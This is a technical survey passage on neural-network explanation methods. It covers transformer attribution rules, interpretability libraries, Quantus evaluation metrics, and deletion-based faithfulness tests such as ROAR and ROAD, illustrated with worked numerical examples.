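Layer-wise relevance propagation needs new rules for transformers because two of their operations have no counterpart in older image classifiers. Attention lets each token collect information from others by multiplying their values by attention weights computed with a softmax. Normalisation layers divide a token's activations by a measure of their overall size. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, has rules for both. The LXT library implements it.

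If an attention weight of 0.8 multiplies a value of 5, the result is 4. Gradient times input attributes 4 to the weight and 4 to the value, so the attributions add up to 8, twice the result. AttnLRP splits the result equally, attributing 2 to each.

The attention weights then pass their relevance back through the softmax. With x as the scores that enter it, s as the weights that leave it and R as the relevance of those weights, the rule is

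relevance of xᵢ = xᵢ · (Rᵢ − sᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ)

For scores (2, 0), the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has relevance 1 and the second 0, the scores receive (0.24, 0), so most of the relevance is lost. Adding 10 to both scores also causes a problem, because the weights stay the same but the relevance becomes (1.43, −1.19). Some transformers do add such a constant, through a bias term in the attention layer. An earlier approach avoided this problem by treating the attention weights as fixed numbers, but it can't explain why the model attended to a word.

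Plain gradient times input fails most clearly at normalisation layers. Suppose a layer divides (3, 4) by their root mean square, 3.54, and returns (0.85, 1.13). For the first output, gradient times input gives (0.54, −0.54), which sums to zero. The sum is zero for every input because scaling all the inputs by the same positive factor leaves the output unchanged. AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant and returns (0.85, 0). This conserves relevance but gives no credit to the second input, which affects the first output through the divisor.

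### Reaching a model's internals

Many researchers want to read and change activations inside a language model instead of scoring its input. Hooks can do this, but each model family has its own code and names for the same parts. TransformerLens and nnsight handle these differences in opposite ways.

TransformerLens has traditionally reimplemented each model in a standard form. The attention pattern of the first layer is always called `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern`, whether the weights come from GPT-2 or Llama, so the same analysis runs on both. The copy may differ from the original, however. Someone has to write a conversion for each new model family, and even a correct conversion can perform the arithmetic in a different order and round differently.

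Some of the differences are deliberate. By default, TransformerLens merges the scaling weights of normalisation layers into the next layer, much as canonizers do with batch normalisation. It also shifts the output weights so that the logits average zero. For example, logits of (5, 3, 1) become (2, 0, −2), which doesn't change the probabilities. In principle, this doesn't affect an attribution of the log probability or of the difference between two logits. But an attribution of the first logit alone explains a value of 2 instead of 5. Users can switch this processing off.

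nnsight wraps the original PyTorch code. The user writes ordinary Python that refers to a layer's input or output, and nnsight runs it at the right moment during the forward pass. No conversion can go wrong, and a new architecture usually works at once. The names, however, are those of the original: the layers are under `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.layers` in Llama. The type of output can differ too. If a layer returns a tuple, `output[0]` is the activations of the whole batch. If it returns a plain tensor, the same expression selects only the first text in the batch, and the program may carry on without an error.

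nnterp, a small library by Clément Dumas, puts uniform names on top of nnsight and keeps the original code. It runs tests when it loads a model. They check that the renamed parts return activations of the expected shape and, where the user asks for attention patterns, that each token's attention weights sum to 1 and that changing them changes the output.

These tests catch a name attached to the wrong part of the model, which is the main risk for a wrapper. A reimplementation needs its outputs compared with the original's on the same text. Even that check is incomplete, because after TransformerLens merges its weights, the activations differ from the original's even though the probabilities match. The two approaches are converging, since newer versions of TransformerLens offer a class, TransformerBridge, that wraps the original model and keeps the uniform names.

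### What circuit-tracer leaves unexplained

circuit-tracer, an open-source library from 2025, implements a method by the AI company Anthropic that traces how a model arrives at its next token. Single neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to many unrelated things. The method therefore uses transcoders, which are separate networks trained to imitate the model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the layers that process each token on its own. A transcoder does this with a large number of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers label the features by looking at texts that activate them.

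The library then builds a replacement model for one prompt:

1. It runs the original model and records all activations.
2. It substitutes the transcoders for the MLPs.
3. It adds an error term wherever a transcoder's output differs from that of the layer it imitates, so that the replacement gives exactly the original output.
4. It fixes the attention patterns and the divisors in the normalisation layers at their recorded values. The effect of one feature on the next is then linear, and the library can compute it with gradients.

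The result is a graph that leads from the prompt through the features to the output.

The error terms are the first gap. If an MLP's output is 10 in some direction and the active features account for 8, the error term supplies the other 2. It appears in the graph as a source with no inputs, so the graph doesn't show where the 2 comes from. The contributions still add up to the model's output, but only because the error term makes up the difference, so they would add up even with a bad transcoder. Users can check for this by looking at how much of the output flows through error terms.

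The graph also treats attention patterns as fixed, so it can show that the model moved information from "dog" to the last word of the prompt, but not why it attended to "dog". In tasks where the hard step is finding the right word to attend to, the graph may therefore leave out the part that matters. circuit-tracer lets users test a graph by changing features and checking whether the original model's output changes as the graph predicts.

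### Credit for training examples

Training-data attribution scores training examples instead of input features. Each score estimates how a model's behaviour would change if that example had been missing from its training. The direct way to measure this is to retrain the model without the example, but doing so for every example takes far too much computation. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *dattri*, gave several faster methods a common interface and tested them. For neural networks, none predicted the effect of removing a single example better than chance, although several worked for linear models. Predicting the effect of training on a different subset was easier. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, used that measure to compare four methods in their own library, with 400 retrained copies of GPT-2. MAGIC, which differentiates through the entire training run, reached a correlation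 of 0.98 with the true effects. SOURCE, which approximates this from a few checkpoints, reached 0.39. EK-FAC and TrackStar, which need only the final model, reached 0.26 and 0.18. MAGIC cannot be applied to the original training of most published models, because their developers release only the final weights. Quirke and colleagues also tested MAGIC on a model with 7 billion parameters, by removing the 10% of training tokens with the highest scores for biosecurity knowledge and retraining. The loss on a biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after they removed random tokens.

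## Quantus: how explanations are scored

People often judge an explanation method by how its heatmaps look, which doesn't show whether a strange result is the fault of the model or the explanation. The heatmaps that marked the copyright notice in the horse photographs, for example, looked strange but were accurate. A plausible heatmap can also mislead, since it may match the viewer's expectations instead of the network's computation.

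Hedström, Weber and colleagues built Quantus, a toolkit that scores explanations with metrics. Their paper, *Quantus* (2022), argues that researchers who compare heatmaps by eye assume that people can recognise a correct explanation, and that this assumption is generally unjustified. The current version, 0.6.0, has more than 35 metrics in six categories, up from 27 in 2022 (Quantus, *A toolkit to evaluate neural network explanations*). It works with PyTorch and TensorFlow and accepts images, time series and tables. Version 0.6.0 came out around July 2025, and its additions include initial support for text classifiers from Hugging Face (Ecosyste.ms, *Recent Releases of quantus*).

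### How a metric runs

Each metric in Quantus is an object. Scoring a batch of explanations takes four steps:

1. The user creates the object and chooses its settings. For maximum sensitivity, these include the number of random samples, the size of the perturbation, and whether to normalise the attributions or take their absolute values.
2. The user calls the object with a model, a batch of inputs, their labels, and either finished attributions or a function that computes them. Localisation metrics also need a mask that marks the object in each image.
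3. The metric prepares the attributions according to the settings.
4. It computes one score per input and returns the list or its average.

Finished attributions can come from any library, such as Captum or Zennit. Robustness metrics also need the function that computes attributions, because they require new attributions for altered versions of the input. If that function uses different settings from the run that produced the finished attributions, the metric will count the difference as instability.

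The labels cause a similar problem. They select the output that the metric examines, so they have to match the output that the attributions explain. In one Quantus tutorial, the network classified 89% of the images correctly. If a user explained the network's predictions but passed the true labels to the metric, it would score about one image in nine against the wrong output.

Scores can also change between versions. Before version 0.2.0, a misspelled setting could go unnoticed, whereas Quantus now stops with an error. Version 0.3.0 replaced the default normalisation because the old one scaled positive and negative values separately. It turned (6, 1, 2, −1) into (1, 0.17, 0.33, −1), which made the weak negative score look as strong as the largest positive one. In version 0.6.0, the developers rewrote five faithfulness metrics to process whole batches. They compared the old and new code on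 30 random runs per sample. According to Ecosyste.ms, statistical tests showed strong agreement in over 90% of cases for metrics with random steps. This makes a large change unlikely, but a study should still give the version number.

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness metrics test whether features with high attributions matter more to the model's output. Most remove features and measure how the output changes. For instance, pixel flipping removes pixels in order of attribution, and infidelity compares the output change the attributions predict with the actual change.

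Faithfulness correlation, which Bhatt and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes random sets of features, all of the same size:

faithfulness correlation = corr( Σ aᵢ over i in S , f(x) − f(x with the features in S replaced) )

Here aᵢ is the attribution of feature i, and the correlation is computed across many random sets S. A Quantus tutorial lists the defaults as 100 sets of 224 features each, black as the replacement value, and Pearson's coefficient as the correlation measure.

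Take an image of four pixels, each with the value 1, and the network

f = 6x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₄

Gradient times input gives (6, 1, 2, −1). Replacing one pixel at a time with 0 lowers the output by exactly these amounts, so the correlation is 1, the best possible score.

The attribution (8, 3, 4, 1) also scores 1, even though it gives pixel 4 a positive value and that pixel lowers the output. It adds 2 to each pixel's correct attribution, which raises the total of every set by the same amount and leaves the correlation unchanged. Multiplying every attribution by 32, as the missing division in Alber's code does, wouldn't change the score either. Taking absolute values of the correct attribution gives (6, 1, 2, 1), which scores 0.95, less than the attribution with the wrong sign for pixel 4.

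Interactions between features are another problem, and Quantus' *User guidelines* warn that most metrics of this type don't account for them. In the two-feature network used earlier, removing either feature alone doesn't change the output, so the correlation for (0.5, 0.5) is undefined when features are removed one at a time.

Faithfulness to a model also differs from faithfulness to the data. Suppose two features are highly correlated and a network uses only the first. An attribution that gives the second feature a score of zero is correct for this network, but after retraining, the network may use the second feature instead. The two attributions would then conflict even if the explanation method works perfectly. A biologist looking for a gene that causes a disease needs to know about both features, while an engineer debugging the network needs to know which one it uses.

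### Robustness

Robustness metrics measure how much an attribution changes when the input changes slightly. Maximum sensitivity, from Yeh and colleagues, takes the largest change within a distance r:

maximum sensitivity = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of ‖A(x + δ) − A(x)‖

A(x) is the attribution for input x, and the double bars denote a norm, such as the L2 norm. Quantus also divides by a second norm, and users can choose both.

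Software can't try every possible δ, so Quantus tries random ones and keeps the largest change. Adding samples can raise this maximum but never lower it, so a score from 10 samples isn't comparable with one from 20. The example code for Quantus lists the two as separate metrics. In the formula above, halving every attribution also halves the score, which favours methods that produce small numbers. Normalising the attributions first removes this advantage.

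A poor score can come from the network itself. The two-feature network has a kink where x₁ + x₂ = 1. Gradient times input gives (0, 0) at (0.51, 0.51) and (0.49, 0.49) at (0.49, 0.49), a change of 0.69. Integrated Gradients changes by only 0.014 between the same two points. Gradient times input is unstable here because it correctly reflects the network's slope, which jumps between 0 and 1 at the kink. Integrated Gradients would be less informative for a user who wants to know the slope.

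Explanation methods that use random numbers, such as LIME and SmoothGrad, can return different attributions for the same input, so their maximum sensitivity can be above zero even when δ is zero.

### Localisation and complexity

Localisation metrics test whether the attribution falls on the object that the label names. A person usually has to mark the object first, with a box or an outline. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of positive attribution inside the marked region M:

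relevance mass accuracy = Σ max(aᵢ, 0) over i in M / Σ max(aᵢ, 0) over all i

Suppose the object covers pixels 1 and 2 of the four-pixel image, and the attribution is again (6, 1, 2, −1). The object contains 7 of the 9 units of positive attribution, so the score is 0.78. If the user switches on absolute values, the total becomes 10 and the score falls to 0.70.

Complexity metrics measure how concisely an attribution identifies a few features. One of them is the entropy of each feature's share of the total:

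complexity = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ = |aᵢ| / Σₖ |aₖ|

The shares are (0.6, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1) and the entropy is 1.09. It would be 0 if one pixel had all the attribution, and ln 4, about 1.39, if all four had equal amounts. Quantus's sparseness metric uses the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. Unlike entropy, the Gini index is higher when the attribution is more concise.

| Metric | What it measures | Score of (6, 1, 2, −1) |
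|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | whether the highest-scoring pixel is in the object | 1 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | share of positive attribution in the object | 0.78 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | share of the top two pixels that are in the object | 0.50 |
| Complexity | entropy | 1.09 |
| Sparseness | Gini index | 0.40 |
| Effective complexity | number of absolute scores above a threshold, here 1.5 | 2 |

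The three localisation metrics give scores from 0.50 to 1 for the same attribution and object. The pointing game score depends only on pixel 1. Relevance rank accuracy ignores how far pixel 1's attribution exceeds the others and counts pixel 3 as a miss because it is in the background. A paper that reports only "localisation" leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret the score.

Large objects also make high scores easy to reach. If an object fills 60% of an image, an attribution of random positive numbers will get a relevance mass accuracy of about 0.6. Quantus recommends scoring a random explanation as a control, which would reveal this effect.

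Neither complexity metric uses the network's output. The attribution (0, 0, 0, 10) has an entropy of 0, the best possible value, although pixel 4 contributes −1 to the output. If a network combines hundreds of pixels, a concise attribution leaves most of them out.

### Randomisation and axioms

Metrics in the randomisation category change something that should alter the explanation and check whether it does. The model parameter randomisation test replaces the network's weights with random ones. The random logit test keeps the network and compares the attribution for one class with that for another class chosen at random. A method that returns nearly the same heatmap for "dog" and "bicycle" can't be explaining either output. But a method that returns random noise can easily pass these tests, because its heatmaps differ each time.

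Axiomatic metrics test properties that an explanation should have by definition. One such property is completeness, but the DeepLIFT examples showed that wrong attributions can satisfy it too.

Input invariance, another axiomatic metric, tests whether the attributions stay the same when a constant is added to the input and the network is adjusted to keep its output the same. In the four-pixel example, adding 1 to every pixel and subtracting 1 inside the network leaves the output at 8. The gradient is also unchanged, but every pixel value is now 2, so gradient times input doubles to (12, 2, 4, −2) and fails the test. Integrated Gradients gives the same doubled result if the baseline stays at 0, but gives the original (6, 1, 2, −1) if the user also moves the baseline to 1. The test result therefore depends on the user's choice of baseline as well as on the method.

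### How the categories conflict

A small example shows how much scores from different categories can conflict. The object again covers pixels 1 and 2, but the network is now f = 2x₃, so its output depends only on the background. The input is still (1, 1, 1, 1). The table compares a constant attribution, a copy of the object mask, and gradient times input, which is correct for this network. Faithfulness correlation uses sets of one pixel, and maximum sensitivity lets each pixel change by up to 0.1 (without normalisation).

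| Attribution | Relevance mass accuracy | Entropy | Faithfulness correlation | Maximum sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant, (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.50 | 1.39 | undefined | 0 |
| object mask, (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.69 | −0.58 | 0 |
| correct, (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

The constant attribution is perfectly robust and contains no information. The object mask is equally robust and has perfect localisation, even though the network never uses the object. The correct attribution scores lowest on both robustness and localisation. Quantus acknowledges that localisation can fail regardless of the explanation if the model doesn't use the object. Localisation is a fair test only when the researcher has other evidence that the network relies on the object, for example because the data contain nothing else that predicts the class.

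Similar conflicts occur in real networks. Quantus' *tutorial qualitative quantitative sensitivity analysis* scores four explanation methods on 14 ImageNet images with the classifier VGG-16. GradientShap approximates SHAP values with gradients, and FusionGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of both the network and the input. Average sensitivity is the mean change in the attribution rather than the maximum.

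| Method | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Relevance rank accuracy (higher is better) | Gini index (higher is more concise) | Similarity to another class's heatmap (lower is better) | Average sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.097 | 0.697 | 0.476 | 0.758 | 0.025 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.001 | 0.672 | 0.577 | 0.862 | 0.017 |
| GradientShap | −0.014 | 0.681 | 0.637 | 0.446 | 0.070 |
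| FusionGrad | 0.085 | 0.778 | 0.217 | 0.971 | 0.004 |

FusionGrad scores best on localisation and robustness, and worst on conciseness and on telling classes apart. Its averaging probably explains much of this, because a heavily smoothed heatmap changes little when the image changes slightly, and apparently also when the class changes.

The tutorial then turns the scores into ranks, but the code makes two mistakes. It reverses the order only for robustness, so FusionGrad ranks first for randomisation with a similarity of 0.971, the worst in its column. It also takes the absolute value of every score before ranking, which places GradientShap's faithfulness of −0.014 above the 0.001 of Integrated Gradients. In a later Quantus tutorial with the network MobileNet V3, the same step ranks Integrated Gradients as the most faithful of the four methods, although its correlation of −0.082 is the lowest.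 Both tutorials present these runs as demonstrations on a few images, but other researchers may copy the code.

FusionGrad's average sensitivity in the later tutorial is 5,729, while the other three methods score between 0.02 and 0.04. It went from the most robust method to by far the least robust after the network, images and noise settings changed. Its similarity between classes also fell to 0.006, which counts as an excellent score on the random logit test but is also what one would expect if noise dominated its heatmaps.

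### Does one setting change the ranking?

Hedström and colleagues use the same four methods to show that a single setting of a faithfulness metric, the replacement value, influences which method ranks highest. The VGG-16 tutorial contains an analysis of this kind with numbers. It computes faithfulness correlation under 320 combinations of settings:

- five replacement values (the image mean, black, white and two kinds of random value)
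- four set sizes, from 2 to 1,792 pixels
- 50 or 100 random sets
- Pearson or Spearman correlation
- with or without absolute values, and with or without normalisation

| Method | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|
| FusionGrad | 30% | 25% |
| Integrated Gradients | 25% | 26% |
| GradientShap | 24% | 24% |
| Gradient | 21% | 25% |

No method consistently ranks first or last, and the tutorial concludes that the evaluation may be highly sensitive to its settings. Each of the four methods ranks first under dozens of settings, so a researcher could choose settings that favor any of them.

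However, drawing the ranks at random would give nearly the same table, with each method first about 25% of the time. Chance is a plausible explanation because the correlations are so small. If an attribution had no relation to the output, a correlation over 50 random sets would still typically be about 0.14 away from zero. Averaging over 14 images reduces this to about 0.04, which is larger than many of the scores the tutorial prints.

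Two of the printed rows support this reading. With white as the replacement value, sets of 1,792 pixels and Pearson correlation, GradientShap scores 0.061 with 50 random sets and ranks second. With 100 sets and everything else the same, it scores 0.012 and ranks last. The number of sets affects only the precision of the estimate, so the fall from second to last is probably noise. (The ranking again uses absolute values, so a strong negative correlation would count as a success.)

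The replacement value may still have a real effect, but this analysis can't isolate it. That would require repeating each setting with several random seeds and checking whether the ranking changes more between settings than between seeds. More images and more random sets would also help. The MobileNet tutorial's main comparison uses only 10 random sets for each of 17 images, so chance alone would typically produce scores about 0.08 away from zero, and all four methods score roughly that or less.

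### A recent use of Quantus

Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, used Quantus to test explanation methods based on a DC decomposition, which writes a function as the difference of two convex functions. They split a trained ReLU network f into two networks g and h with non-negative weights, so that f = g − h. The split uses the identity

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b

For a = 2 and b = 5, the ReLU returns 0, while the two parts are 5 and 5. For a = 1 and b = 2, it also returns 0, but the parts are 2 and 2. The split network therefore keeps information that the original discards, while producing the same output. SplitGrad computes attributions from the split network's gradients, which it corrects to keep them from becoming too large. SplitCAM multiplies these corrected gradients by activations, similarly to LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM.

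The evaluation covers VGG16 and ResNet18 on 566 test images with outlined objects. Zimmermann and Loho kept Quantus's recommended defaults except where they state otherwise:

- Pixel flipping removes 112 pixels per step and replaces them with the image mean. The score is the area under the curve of the output's fall, over the first 5% and the first 20% of pixels.
- Maximum sensitivity uses 25 random samples.
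- Quantus takes absolute values only for maximum sensitivity. For the other metrics, Zimmermann and Loho decided separately for each method whether to use them, and a column in their results records the choice.

The full configurations and random seeds are in the supplementary code. For methods that can work on several layers, the layer was chosen on 50 separate validation images. Reporting these details is much better than saying only that a study "used Quantus", because other researchers can see which numbers are comparable with their own.

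The table shows some of the results for VGG16. Selectivity, like pixel flipping, is a faithfulness metric that removes the highest-scoring features first.

| Method | Pointing game (higher is better) | Selectivity (lower is better) | Pixel flipping, first 5% (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitCAM, layer 26 | 0.938 | 4.711 | 0.165 |
| SplitCAM, layer 14 | 0.836 | 2.727 | 0.300 |
| Guided backpropagation, layer 5 | 0.887 | 3.448 | 0.240 |
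| LayerCAM, layer 14 | 0.798 | 2.792 | 0.317 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.797 | 4.838 | 0.262 |
| Random attribution | 0.458 | 3.570 | 0.203 |

SplitCAM has the best pointing-game score and the best selectivity, but at different layers, so a user can't get both from one version. At layer 26, where it finds the object most often, it does worse than a random attribution on both faithfulness metrics.

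Integrated Gradients scores better than the random attribution on pixel flipping but clearly worse on selectivity, although both metrics are supposed to measure faithfulness. Either Integrated Gradients ranks pixels worse than chance in some respect, or a method can score well on selectivity in this set-up for reasons other than faithfulness, such as scattered removals disrupting the whole image. The comparison with the random attribution doesn't show which explanation is correct.

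Zimmermann and Loho overstate their results when they write in their abstract that the split methods improve on the state of the art in all of Quantus's metric categories for both networks. They tested three of the six categories, and on ResNet18 Grad-CAM has a maximum sensitivity of 0.131, compared with 0.219 for the best split method (lower is better). SplitCAM leads LayerCAM in the pointing game on that network by 0.972 to 0.971, a difference of about one image. They are more careful in their conclusion, where they concede that no single method is excellent on every metric.

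One of their experiments comes close to the constant attribution in the example above. When they switched off the correction in SplitGrad on VGG16, maximum sensitivity fell from 0.440 to 0.028, by far the best value among the settings they tried, but the pointing-game score fell from 0.947 to 0.401, below the 0.458 of a random attribution.

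## Deletion tests and the choice of replacement value

Faithfulness metrics that remove pixels from an image have to replace them with another value, such as black, grey or random noise, because a network needs a number in every position. This replacement value plays the same role as the baseline does in Integrated Gradients, and the choice of value can determine which explanation method scores best.

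### Pixel flipping, deletion and insertion

Pixel flipping works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution for the image and rank the pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the top pixel, or a small batch of top pixels, and record the output for the chosen class.
3. Continue down the ranking, recording the output each time, until no original pixels remain.
4. Plot the output against the fraction of pixels replaced and compute the area under the curve.

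A good attribution makes the output fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is a better score. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) extended the test from binary inputs to colour images to get an objective measure of heatmap quality.

The earlier four-pixel network, f = 6x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₄, outputs 8 when every pixel is 1. The correct attribution is (6, 1, 2, −1), so the test sets pixels 1, 3, 2 and 4 to the replacement value of 0, in that order. The output changes to 2, then 0, −1 and 0. The area under this curve is 1.25 if the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, compared with an average of 4 for a random order.

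Researchers also run the test backwards, removing the least relevant pixels first. The output should then stay high for as long as possible. In this example, the output goes from 8 to 9, 8, 6 and 0, and the area is 6.75. They call the two orders MoRF (most relevant first) and LeRF (least relevant first).

Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values and restores the original pixels, highest score first. The output goes from 0 to 6, 8, 9 and 8, and the area is again 6.75. With the same replacement value, insertion passes through the same images as LeRF removal in reverse order, so the two areas always match.

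Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) gave the deletion and insertion tests their current form in *RISE*, where they measured the probability of the predicted class. They considered these tests fairer than localisation metrics, which penalise an attribution for marking the road even if the network partly relies on the road to recognise a car.

They used a different replacement for each test, though. For insertion they started from a blurred copy of the image, because the network can classify an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background as a balloon. Blurring also gave every method a higher score. For deletion they used a constant value, because a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred patch from its surroundings, and the aim was "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". A constant patch can also fool a classifier by looking like something else, so this isn't quite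 the same as measuring importance.

The explanation method in the same paper, also called RISE, dims random parts of the image to zero and records the output, so it computes its attributions in much the same way as the deletion test evaluates them.

### One function, two rankings

A function of two features shows how much the replacement value matters. Let f = 3x₁ + x₂, with input (0.5, 0.9) and output 2.4.

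| Replacement value | Fall when x₁ is replaced | Fall when x₂ is replaced | Deletion area, x₁ first | Deletion area, x₂ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 2.30 | 2.10 |

The attribution that ranks x₁ first is better if the replacement value is 0, but the one that ranks x₂ first is better if the value is 0.5, because x₁ is already 0.5 and replacing it changes nothing.

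In a linear model with weights wᵢ, replacing feature i by r lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − r). Ranking the features by this amount gives the best deletion score, and Integrated Gradients with baseline r assigns each feature this same amount. Integrated Gradients therefore gets the best possible score on a linear model when the baseline and the replacement value are the same, but may not when they differ.

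Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, which they released in December 2025, tested the effect on real image classifiers. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images with the network ResNet50V2. They tried 11 replacements:

- zero, the mean or median colour of the dataset, or a random colour
- the mean colour of the image itself
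- uniform or normal noise
- pixels shuffled across the whole image or within a small area
- an image with its Fourier magnitudes or phases scrambled (a Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude and a phase)

The ranking of the methods under deletion depended heavily on the replacement, so a researcher could pick a replacement that favours a particular method. Deletion was just as unreliable when Picard and colleagues tested it on a Vision Transformer, a newer type of image classifier, with nine replacements and 6,000 explanations. With this many images, chance is much less likely to explain the changes in rank than it was in the Quantus tutorial. But they show the changes in charts without quantifying them, and some of the swaps may be between methods with nearly equal scores.

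They also offer proofs for linear models. With zero as the replacement, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, occlusion and RISE all give the best order, which agrees with the formula above. They claim that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best when the replacement adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to the pixel, but this is wrong. The noise averages 0.5, so adding it to x₁ in the example raises the output by 1.5 on average, and adding it to x₂ raises it by 0.5. Starting with x₂ therefore gives the smaller deletion area, but the gradient, (3, 1), ranks x₁ first. The general conclusion that the best order depends on the replacement still holds.

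Blücher and colleagues proposed symmetric relevance gain, the insertion score minus the deletion score, as a remedy. Picard and colleagues tested it with 12 methods and ten replacements and found that it also depended on the replacement. The same is true for the function above. The order that starts with x₁ has a gain of 0.30 when the replacement is 0 and −0.20 when it is 0.5. The opposite order has gains of −0.30 and 0.20.

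### Images unlike the training data

A photograph with half its pixels replaced with grey is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything in an ordinary training set. If the network's output falls, the missing pixels may have been important, or the network may just handle unfamiliar images badly.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images with the mean colour. The accuracy of their ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still in the images, but the original network couldn't use it.

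Strange images are a bigger problem for insertion than for deletion, because insertion starts with none of the original pixels. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion for this reason, though its own explanation method also does best on deletion. It adds that sharp heatmaps tend to do well on deletion and spread-out ones on insertion.

Picard and colleagues measured how far out of distribution an altered image was by comparing the network's internal activations for it with those for the most similar training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from strongly out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal. On ResNet50V2, changing the replacement value affected insertion rankings less than deletion rankings. They think this is because insertion gives the highest scores to whatever brings the image back to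 normal fastest. If so, the stable rankings are weak evidence of faithfulness.

None of the existing replacements both removed information well and kept images close to the training data. Many weren't even neutral, since the network often confidently predicted a class for an image made up entirely of the replacement.

Picard and colleagues therefore compute a special replacement image for each network. They fix the magnitudes of its waves at the average for the dataset, so that it has roughly the texture of a photograph, and search for the phases φ that minimise

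‖h(image(φ))‖²

where h is the list of activations that enter the network's last layer. If these are all zero, the output consists only of the last layer's biases, so the image provides no evidence for any class. The results looked very different across nine networks, which suggests that no single picture is empty for all of them.

This replacement gave a better trade-off between removing information and staying close to the training data. Part of that improvement follows from the method, since the search minimises the activations that produce the output. An image that is half photograph and half replacement is still a composite, unlike an ordinary photograph. The better trade-off also doesn't show that the resulting rankings of explanation methods are correct.

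Picard and colleagues argue that filling each gap with realistic content from a generative model can make a deletion test give a correct attribution a bad score. Their example is a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. When the test deletes the snow, the generative model paints in new snow, so the output hardly changes even though the network relies on the snow.

### ROAR: retraining after removal

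Hooker and colleagues turned their retraining experiment into a benchmark, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain):

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top 10% of pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with 30, 50, 70 and 90%, training five networks each time.

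A larger fall in accuracy indicates a better attribution. The new network was trained on images with grey pixels, so the fall should no longer be due to those pixels being unfamiliar.

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of explanation methods on three image datasets. They also ran a version of the test that keeps the highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. Across both versions, they trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, for a total of 2,700 training runs. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking, and often worse. SmoothGrad didn't improve on them, but SmoothGrad squared and VarGrad did far better than random.

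The poor results were partly due to the signs of the scores. Ranking pixels by raw score puts those with large negative scores at the bottom of the list. Squaring the scores first moves these pixels to the top, and this change alone made the three basic methods perform slightly better than random.

The main objection to ROAR is that it doesn't test the network that the attribution explains. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that it measures retrained networks, and so indicates whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. If the data contain a copy of a removed feature, the new network can use the copy, so accuracy doesn't fall even when the attribution was correct. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but reply that if accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

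They defend retraining with an artificial dataset of 16 features, only four of which contain information about the label. They ranked the other 12 first, which they consider the worst possible ranking. As features were removed in that order, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held steady until all 12 were gone. They conclude that the test without retraining had made a completely wrong ranking look good.

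The formula for the data suggests that the original model generally depends on the 12 features. All 16 features contain the same random noise in different amounts, so a linear model can use the 12 to cancel the noise in the other four. For example, if one feature is signal plus noise and another is only noise, subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal. The original model loses accuracy without the 12, but a retrained model can learn to cancel the noise using the four alone. The ranking is wrong about which features predict the label, but it is at least partly right about what the original model uses.

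### ROAD: filling the gaps from their neighbours

Retraining also creates a new problem, because the network can learn from the shape of the removed region. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution marks the object, ROAR replaces those pixels with grey, and the retrained network uses the position of the grey patch to find the answer. Accuracy stays high, so the good attribution gets a bad score.

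In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured this leak on the small images of CIFAR-10 by training networks on only the masks, which record the pixels a method would remove. For one method, SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Their alternative, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), makes the holes hard to see. It sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

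pixel = (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) / 6 + (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours) / 12

If several neighbouring pixels are missing, the software solves their equations together. For example, if a single row has two missing pixels between values of 0 and 3, and each must equal the average of its neighbours, the solution is 1 and 2. ROAD then adds a little random noise so that a network can't learn to spot pixels that are exact averages.

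Rong and colleagues ranked eight explanation methods in several ways and used rank correlation to measure how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Rankings compared | Constant value | Noisy interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
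| with and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| with and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

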